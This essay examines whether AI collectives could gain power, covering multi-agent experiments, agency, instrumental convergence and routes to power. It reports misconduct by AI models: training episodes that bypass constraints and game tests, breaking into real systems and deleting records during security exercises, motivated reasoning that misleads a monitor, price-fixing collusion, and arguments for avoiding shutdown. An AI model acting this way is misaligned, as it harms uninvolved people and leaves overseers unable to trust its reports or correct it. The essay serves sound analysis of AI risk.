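Training a mathematician or a surgeon takes years, and their skills can't be copied into another person. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Producing it is slow and expensive, but the developer can then load it onto as many computers as it can pay for. Every copy starts with all the skills of the original, so the developer doesn't have to assess each one, whereas an employer who hired 999 people would spend months finding out what they could do. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set 1,000 copies of one model to work on a single mathematical proof. One obstacle was hardware. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs of that size crashed or needed a restart, so Anthropic gave each agent its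 own small virtual machine.

An AI model can be run faster, whereas paying people overtime gets an employer more hours but not quicker thought. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs through billions of steps. Much of that advantage disappears in practice because a model does an enormous number of calculations for each word it writes. Still, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode, already on sale, that generates text up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price.

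Sharing knowledge is harder. A model works from its context, which is the text available to it at the time, such as instructions, files, messages and its own earlier reasoning. A developer can copy a context along with the model, so a thousand agents can begin with exactly the same briefing, whereas people need a meeting and may leave it with different ideas of what they agreed. But once agents start on separate tasks, their contexts diverge, and in most current teams they then learn what the others know only from messages and shared files.

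AI agents are often bad at pooling what each of them knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or investment. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running other models only 17 to 36 per cent. Human committees fail in the same way, because they tend to discuss what everybody already knows. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so machines can often do better by giving one agent all the information than by having several agents confer.

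AI agents also have a large advantage in learning, but it comes with a delay because the developer has to train the model first. When an experienced engineer resigns, her apprentices have picked up only part of what she knows. A developer can keep a model indefinitely, and if further training teaches it a new skill, every copy made from the new weights has that skill in full. But whatever an agent works out during a task stays in its context, and is lost unless the agent writes it down or the developer later trains the model on it. For now, agents mostly share day-to-day discoveries as people do, by leaving notes, although other agents can read the notes much faster than people could.

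### What a hundred thousand copies can save

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the steps of a job that have to follow one another limit how much extra processors can help. If such steps make up a fraction s of the job, and N workers divide the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job would take one worker 1,000 days, and 5 per cent of it, or 50 days, has to happen in sequence. 100,000 copies of that worker could split the other 950 days of work and finish it in about a quarter of an hour. The 50 days remain, so the whole job is only about 20 times faster, and adding more copies can't improve on that. If the copies also do every step ten times faster, the 50 days become five, and the job is about 200 times faster.

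Some steps may also involve waiting that neither more copies nor faster agents can shorten. Cells in a dish grow at their own pace, and a regulator reads an application at human speed. The table shows what happens when 10 or all 50 of the sequential days are spent on this kind of waiting.

| Copies | Speed of each copy | Days of unavoidable waiting | Total days | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
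| 1 | normal | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 | normal | 0 | 59.5 | 17 |
| 100,000 | normal | 0 | 50.0 | 20 |
| 100,000 | ten times | 0 | 5.0 | 200 |
| 100,000 | ten times | 10 | 14.0 | 71 |
| 100,000 | ten times | 50 | 50.0 | 20 |

If all 50 days are spent waiting, the tenfold speed saves almost no time. Amdahl's law also overestimates the speedup because it leaves out coordination overhead. In practice, 100,000 agents would send each other messages, duplicate work and wait for each other's files.

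It is too strict in another respect, because it assumes the job is fixed. A developer with 100,000 copies would not normally put them all on one job. It could run 1,000 such jobs at once, with 100 copies on each, and finish each job nearly 17 times faster than a single worker would. A large collective can also reorganise the work so that less of it is sequential, for example by running a hundred experiments side by side where a small laboratory would run them one after another. So the ceiling of 20 is a reason to doubt that copies alone would produce one sudden breakthrough, but it does not mean that a machine collective would achieve only 20 times as much as one machine.

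### Machine collectives in late 2026

How much a collective has to coordinate depends partly on how much each member can do alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent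 in every version, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

These are mostly software tasks, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

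The most impressive collective work by AI agents so far has been in formalising mathematical proofs. Formalising a proof means rewriting it, down to the most trivial step, in a language such as Lean so that a computer can verify the logic. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 129 pages in 1995, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has led a community effort to formalise a proof of the theorem since 2024, and people expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did so in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. They proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with only occasional instructions from one researcher on what to do next.

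The agents' first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could use the graph to find a piece that was ready to be proved and take it on. The model had been good enough for the job before the move, but the agents had lacked a way to coordinate their work.

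Martin's 1,000 agents later repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them, using a shared database that they organised themselves. They took 28.7 hours, used a third as much text and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The larger team may not explain why the work was nine times faster, because the agents also ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas left over from the first project. The original project generated about six billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At Fable 5.2's public price of $40 per million tokens of output, that would cost $240,000, a small sum for work that was expected to take specialists years.

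The start-up Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that formalised it in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents' work revealed 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair. The project also had 31 human contributors, who are named in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

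Neither project had to find the original proof. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's point that the Fermat result is verification, not new mathematics, and calls verification the easier half. Formal proofs are also close to ideal for a machine collective. Unlike the work of most human organisations, they break into thousands of small statements, and the computer rejects a faulty piece before anyone can build on it.

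Searching for security flaws in software is another job that divides easily. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them search 15 open-source projects. The agents, running a model called Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the remaining parts, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws. The agents on the forum built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and searched wherever seemed most promising, so they gained mainly from choosing their own targets.

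Recursive self-improvement (RSI) may also have begun. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders cannot easily check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. A doubled rate is not yet an explosion, which would require each improvement to speed up the next by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

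### When more agents do worse

Agents in a team can also be less careful than the same model working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and, separately, a team of one manager and eight programmers to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because treating even 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each would exceed the budget, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives.

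With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models did not make worse teams on every task, however. In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

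Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers in a team tended to finish their own modules without running the whole program on real data, and those that did notice missed cases were more likely to pass the problem on or explain it away. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, 84 per cent of the gap disappeared. On the news task, these behaviours consistently helped to explain the gap only for Opus 4.7. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help on either task. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification at the start and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

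This is evidence about safety more than ability, since a program that missed more patients also saved more money. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites earlier simulations in which firms staffed by agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned, which is the more worrying combination for control.

They did find a loss of ability in their own experiments, which covered 77 scenarios where agents serve different people but share a resource. In one group of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and the shared computing budget was too small for all the jobs. One coordinating agent that served everybody achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 32 per cent with Sonnet 5. Separate agents achieved 30 and 12 per cent when they could message each other, and 7 and 2 per cent when they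 could not. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

Letting agents message each other did not always help either. In scenarios about booking urgent patients into a full clinic, Opus 5 agents that could only read and write shared patient notes succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, while those that could also send messages succeeded in 69.5 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues mention other research in which coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps must be done in order. This is roughly what one would expect, since adding agents does little to speed up such tasks (Amdahl's law) and coordinating them takes extra work.

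Larger projects, in which every agent builds on the others' work, are harder still. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The games were bad however the agents organised themselves, even when one acted as chief executive. With two older models, the fraction of work that agents merged into the shared program fell steeply as the group grew. Two newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of its work.

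These experiments count less against premise 2 than they first appear to, because none of them includes a team of people. They compare a group of agents with a single agent, and people in groups also leave problems to each other, fail to share useful information and quarrel over budgets. The single coordinator that beat Paliskara's teams is itself a way of pooling intelligence that people can hardly match, since it read every user's request in one context, whereas a human manager could not take 52 phone calls in a morning and remember them all.

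The remedies are also easy to apply. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to put urgent patients off by offering alternatives, to act on information that came through somebody else, and to make the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. Changing the habits of a hospital's staff would take much longer than adding three instructions to a prompt. But instructions that work in one setting may not work in another, and nobody has yet found a short set that would let 80 agents make a good game. Machines already pool intelligence better than people on work that can be split into separate parts and checked by a computer, but the evidence does not yet show that they do so on work that depends on judgement and constant mutual adjustment.

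### Shared goals or shared habits

Mistrust makes it harder for people to cooperate. Colleagues compete for promotion, and companies pay lawyers and auditors to watch their partners. Bostrom expected copies of one program to avoid much of this because they could all have the same goal. So far, copies reliably share habits, but they share a goal only if somebody gives them the same one.

Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent forced the others out or never reached a settlement. Having identical weights was not enough to make these agents work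 together. Copies might still share some deeper aim left over from their training, but premise 3 covers whether models have such aims.

Copies of an AI agent can work against each other even when they have the same instruction. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one computing job each and told them to get their own jobs done. One server could take six jobs per round and the other could take two. In one version, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose the larger server in the first round. The ten it turned away all tried the smaller one in the second, and the eight still waiting all went back to the larger one in the third. This happened in all 12 groups. Two jobs were still unfinished after three rounds,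 although a sensible split would have finished them all in two. The agents finished sooner when they could not see the request counts.

Every agent in the experiment behaved reasonably given what the others had just done, but problems arose because they all reasoned alike. Anthropic saw the same conformity in freer settings. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another run, agents told to create something impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of project, and those with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could have warned each other. A second opinion from a copy is therefore worth less than one from a different person, since the copy will probably miss the same things.

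This complicates the case for copying. Perfect copyists never improve in Henrich's model, and copies of an AI model that always behaved identically would gain nothing from their numbers. Real copies vary a little, by chance and because their contexts differ, and a small change may be enough to make them vary more. In some groups, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number without telling it how to use the number. Agents running on two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, then spread out across the servers and completed more jobs. Developers can also mix different models in one team, so conformity looks more like a weakness of current collectives than a permanent limit.

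Similar agents can also cooperate easily against the people they affect. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

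### A mixed society of people and machines

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always grown by joining minds together in new ways, through language, writing, law and bureaucracy, and that AI continues this pattern. They reject the idea of a single machine mind that leaves humanity behind. Instead, they expect that one person will direct many agents, one agent will serve many people, and people and agents will join and leave these groups many times a day. They report that even a single reasoning model does better on hard problems because its reasoning resembles a debate among different points of view. They conclude that the important work is to design institutions for this society of people and agents, including AI systems that let branches of government check companies and one another.

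In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that no individual can. In his view, engineers who separate AI from people make it dangerous, because it loses the feedback that would keep it stable, and less useful, because it no longer fits into the way people work.

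Both arguments weaken the picture of one giant computer more than they weaken premise 2, which is already about many minds working together. A corporation is also a poor guide to what a machine collective could do, because people in a corporation can resign or go to the newspapers if they dislike what it is doing. Evans and colleagues expect their mixed society to have eight billion people among hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, so people could belong to it without having much influence over it.

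The main reply to the mixed-society view is that people may slow such a society down. In the 1,000-day job example, a collective that finishes in 14 days spends ten of them waiting. If it is waiting for human approval, its owner could save time by removing that step. Anthropic expects some institutions to become mixtures of people and AI, and others to become agent-only because agents outcompete people on speed or cost.

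People who slow the work down still have some bargaining power as long as the work can't be done without them. They have better judgement than models on some of METR's tasks, and a law can require a human signature whether or not the human adds anything. But people's advantage in judgement shrinks as models improve, and requiring signatures costs money, which gives competing companies and countries a reason to drop the requirement. In the Fermat project of August 2026, a researcher occasionally told the agents what to work on next. In the repeat that Martin described in November, nobody did, and the lead agent received 19 automatic reminders of how much time was left.

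## When a machine counts as an agent with aims of its own

Premise 3 is that some of the machines that pool intelligence so well will be agents with aims that people did not choose. This combines two claims, because a machine could be an agent and still have exactly the aims its makers intended.

### Degrees of agency

Many systems pursue goals and adjust their plans to some degree, so treating agency as a matter of degree is more useful than sorting systems into agents and non-agents. Systems differ in how much they plan, whether they persist after a failure, how many different methods they can use, and how far in the future their goals lie.

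| System | Planning | Persistence | Range of means | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | Repeats one response | Heating on or off | Minutes |
| Chess engine | Very deep | Replans after each move | Legal moves | One game |
| Corporation | Years ahead, unevenly | Outlasts its staff and strategies | Almost anything money can buy | Decades |
| Coding agent, 2026 | Many steps | Tries other routes for hours | Most things a computer can do | Hours to days |

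No person can outplan a good chess engine at chess, but the engine is harmless because it can only make legal moves. It cannot bribe the referee or stop anybody from closing the program. A corporation plans much less well than the engine, but it can hire lawyers, buy its rivals and lobby for new laws. It can also have an aim that few of its members share. Most people at a tobacco company might prefer that the public smoked less, and the company could still work hard to sell more cigarettes.

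A coding agent has some of a corporation's range and some of a chess engine's narrow focus. Given an instruction such as "make this program run faster", it reads the files, writes code, runs it, and tries something else if the result is no better. It can use nearly anything it can reach through a computer. But its goal usually comes from the user and lasts only until the task ends.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so is the best way to predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations but can safely predict that it will take an undefended queen. On this approach, a machine has an aim of its own if that aim predicts its behaviour better than its instructions do when the two conflict. The test is hard to apply because the aim and the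 instructions rarely conflict in ordinary use.

Agency in this sense does not require consciousness. A corporation, for example, can plan decades ahead, though it presumably feels nothing. Premise 3 therefore doesn't depend on whether any AI system has experiences, which is an open question.

### Why a capable agent might conflict with people

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, high intelligence does not guarantee that a machine will pursue worthwhile goals. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence has the final goal of making paperclips. It could fully understand why people find this pointless and still keep making them.

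The thesis assumes that learning more facts does not by itself give an agent new things to care about, a view usually traced to David Hume. Some philosophers think that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. If they are right, a superintelligence might come to act morally through reasoning, but clever people often knowingly do wrong, which is a reason not to rely on this. The thesis is also only about what is possible. A highly intelligent machine could have kind goals or terrible ones, and the thesis gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

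The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate goals serve many different final goals. Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it further. Money and computing power help with almost any project, and an agent that has been shut down can't do much for its goal, so agents with very different final goals would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

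A toy calculation shows why many goals would favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and bring about any one of k other outcomes. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best for the machine's goal, shutdown is best for only 1 in k + 1 goals. That is a quarter of goals when k is 3 and 1 per cent when k is 99. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

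But the calculation treats goals as random, whereas developers try hard to produce particular ones, including a willingness to accept shutdown. It also assumes that the machine knows people might switch it off, can do something about it, and loses nothing by trying. A machine that would have to fight its operators to keep running might better achieve its goal by cooperating.

Developers' efforts are reassuring only to the extent that training works. Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding some outputs and adjusting the model's weights to make such outputs more likely, not by writing an aim into it. Two aims that produce the same behaviour during training therefore earn the same reward. For example, a model that aims to write correct code and one that aims to pass the tests behave the same way as long as the tests catch every mistake.

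Anthropic found traces of this problem when it examined the training of Mythos 5. Late in training, an automated classifier flagged about 2 per cent of episodes because the model had recognised a constraint and then justified bypassing it. In 42 per cent of all flagged episodes, the model argued roughly that the tests wouldn't check.

This matters outside training only if the bad habit carries over to new situations, and there is some evidence that it can. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat for reward, then placed it in a simulation where the only way to finish a task was to attack another company. It attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did.

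Training can also make models better. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where it was rewarded for admitting failure. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 10 is worst, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Training evidently influences what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, but developers can't yet be sure what they have taught it.

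### How much agency is enough

Grace objects that "goal-directed" is too vague a term to support this argument. Its clearest meaning is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure, given what it believes. Such a machine has reason to control anything that could affect its score, which may be everything. But exact maximisation would take an impossible amount of calculation, so real machines and people are at best what Grace calls pseudo-agents. A weak pseudo-agent could be a robot that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would never look for a new way to tidy the house, let alone seek power to do so.

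Some writers expect weak agents to turn into strong ones, because an agent with inconsistent preferences does badly by its own standards, which gives it a reason to fix them. Grace doubts that the fixes would always help. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

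Buyers may not want maximisers either. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and expects a similar preference about machines. The history of Mythos 5 suggests that this preference offers limited protection. Anthropic trained one version of the model with early exercises on respecting limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now regards leaving the exercises out as a mistake, and its later models have behaved better. Customers and developers want predictable machines, but they may not notice which one is less predictable until something goes wrong.

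Grace is right that an argument about utility maximisers does not automatically apply to anything weaker. But Premise 3 requires only an agent persistent and resourceful enough to cause serious trouble in pursuit of an aim nobody chose. Nobody has shown exactly how much agency that takes, so it is hard to say how close present systems are.

Grace's other objection is that only long-term goals give an agent much reason to seek power. Someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time raising money to invest in better chess. Suppose an agent has H days for a job and could spend the first t of them acquiring resources that multiply its rate of work by m. Starting at once yields H days' worth of work, and preparing first yields m(H − t), so preparing is better only if

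H > mt / (m − 1)

If the resources take ten days to get and double the agent's rate of work, getting them saves time only on a job that would otherwise take more than 20 days. If they make the agent ten times faster, a job of just over 11 days is long enough. A short horizon therefore protects people from power that takes a long time to acquire, such as wealth or political influence, but much less from power that is quick to acquire, such as unauthorised access to a computer, which could be worth having even for an agent with only an afternoon to work.

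AI agents may also come to have longer-term goals. Plenty of people would pay for an agent that could run a business for five years. Grace thinks the demand for machines with very long-term goals may be limited, because people rarely plan a hundred years ahead. That seems plausible, but five years is long enough to make money and allies worth accumulating.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI need not be an agent with goals of its own. Companies could instead develop a growing set of services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources and time. One service might translate documents, another design a circuit, and another check the design. Automated research would keep producing new services, so the set could do anything a general agent could, including improve itself. People would decide what to use it for.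 Drexler does not deny that somebody could build a powerful agent with open-ended goals, but he thinks people could get nearly all the benefits without one.

A common reply is that agents are more useful. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts on its own conclusions will outperform one that must wait for a person to read its advice. An agent can also choose what to learn and which calculations are worth doing. On this view, competition will push companies to turn their services into agents even if everyone would be safer without them.

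By 2026 the market had moved much closer to Branwen's view. Companies sell general models that take a goal, choose their own steps and work for hours, and the same model can write software, prove theorems and search for security flaws. People also supervise individual steps less. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has a mode in which an automated classifier checks the agent's actions, and the user has to decide only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row. Drexler's forecast was more accurate in other respects. Most agents are still services with one job and a limited budget, and large projects use many temporary agents rather than one permanent machine with a single plan.

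Drexler claims that bounded services could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI. This may still be true despite the commercial spread of agents, since people can choose a riskier design when a safer one would do. But that spread is a reason to doubt that they will choose the safer design unprompted. Drexler's proposal also depends on machines staying within the bounds of their tasks, and in the summer of 2026 several went beyond them.

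### Models that left their tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it got into a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and couldn't. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case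 as severe.

In July Anthropic said that the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation, but by September it thought it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, but other copies, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the task history, were much more likely to interpret it as real. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

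The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July during a security exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into the software of a developer with no connection to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

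*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation to find out what would have stopped the model. They edited its notes to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person and had no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue with the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces of information. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect, reducing this to three runs in 25.

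The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. One was that the computer's date was 2026, which was the correct year. All 15 supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion would presumably have produced some errors in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to complete the task, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

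To find out whether the behaviour was limited to one incident, they tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four models, including Anthropic's three newer ones, did so in 1 per cent or less. These low figures may overstate Anthropic's progress, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment and may have behaved well partly for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

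Other cases occurred outside security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was restricted or required a fee, and evaded limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier incidents.

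### Recklessness and plans for power

Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to retrieve the secret data but, as far as anyone can tell, sought access only for that purpose. The early version of Opus 4.6 even tried to stop working, which a model determined to keep running would be unlikely to do. The incidents are good evidence that some models pursue assigned tasks recklessly, but they are not evidence that any model planned to gain power.

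Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model acts on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The evidence comes largely from staged scenarios, some involving blackmail or corporate espionage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Claude coached a person into leaking information although nobody had told it to. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, warned that experimenters can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and said Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present AI as very dangerous. Staged scenarios can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, but they are poor evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary work.

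The real incidents support a modest form of instrumental convergence. Models working on a narrow task acquired access that nobody had given them because it seemed useful for finishing the task. The incidents also support the weaker form of premise 3, which covers badly specified goals. Anthropic asked models for the secret data in its exercises without stating which systems were off limits, and no one there wanted them to break into a stranger's database to get it. The stronger form, in which a machine carries aims from one task to the next, remains a prediction.

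A reckless model could threaten control even without aims of its own, because it can mislead the people or systems meant to catch its recklessness. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. More capable models may also be able to do more damage. In AISI's 100 exercises, when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its stated reason was usually a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5's was more often that the attack was harmful or out of bounds.

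A plan to gain power would be harder to correct than recklessness. A reckless agent has little reason to hide what it did, so its owners can study the record and train the next version differently, as Anthropic did. An agent with a lasting aim that conflicted with its owners' wishes would have reason to behave well during tests and to resist being retrained. But the two kinds of agent become more alike as their tasks get longer. An agent told to make a company as profitable as possible over ten years would have reason to gather money and allies and to avoid being replaced, even if it cared only about the job its owners had given it.

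## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Premise 4 is that machines with aims people did not choose could win contests with people for power. An agent can have good reason to gather money and allies and still fail to get any. Richard Ngo illustrates this in *AGI safety from first principles*. Science makes modern people far more capable than Stone Age people, but Ngo very much doubts that one modern person, sent back with only present-day knowledge, could take over the Stone Age world.

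The visitor would know more than anyone else alive about germs, steel and electricity, but would have no ore or furnace and could not ask for help in the local language. Much of what modern people know is how to use things that others make, and few could build a furnace from nothing. A band of hunters who distrusted the visitor could also quickly put a stop to the work.

| What the visitor lacks | Could software have it? |
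|---|---|
| Numbers | Yes, as many copies as there are computers to run them |
| Communication | Yes, in most written languages and with billions of people online |
| Practical know-how | Partly, since books and manuals cover some skills better than others |
| Infrastructure | It exists already, but people own and maintain it |
| Trust and legal standing | Only if people grant them or the software obtains them by deception |

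Software is much better placed than the visitor, who would have to build an economy first, because it arrives in a world that already has power stations, banks and an internet. But people control the last two items in the table, so premise 4 depends largely on whether intelligence is enough to get these things from people who don't want to give them up. Ngo thinks the answer depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what AI systems are doing, how tightly people restrict those systems, and how well people coordinate with each other.

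### Four routes to power

An agent could use intelligence to gain power by inventing technology, planning better than its rivals, persuading people, or coordinating work on a scale nobody else can match.

Technology has probably changed the balance of power between human societies more than anything else. Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it would give raw power and make dangerous technologies easier to obtain, and that the danger of rogue machines is secondary. If so, an obedient superintelligence would also be dangerous in the wrong hands. However, new technology usually arrives slowly, because somebody has to run experiments and build factories.

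Good strategy can increase an agent's power quickly because it makes better use of what the agent already has. It includes choosing the right moment, anticipating how others will respond, and finding a weak point in an otherwise strong system. Persuasion lets an agent use other people's resources. For example, a machine that could talk an engineer into giving it a password would not need to break the encryption.

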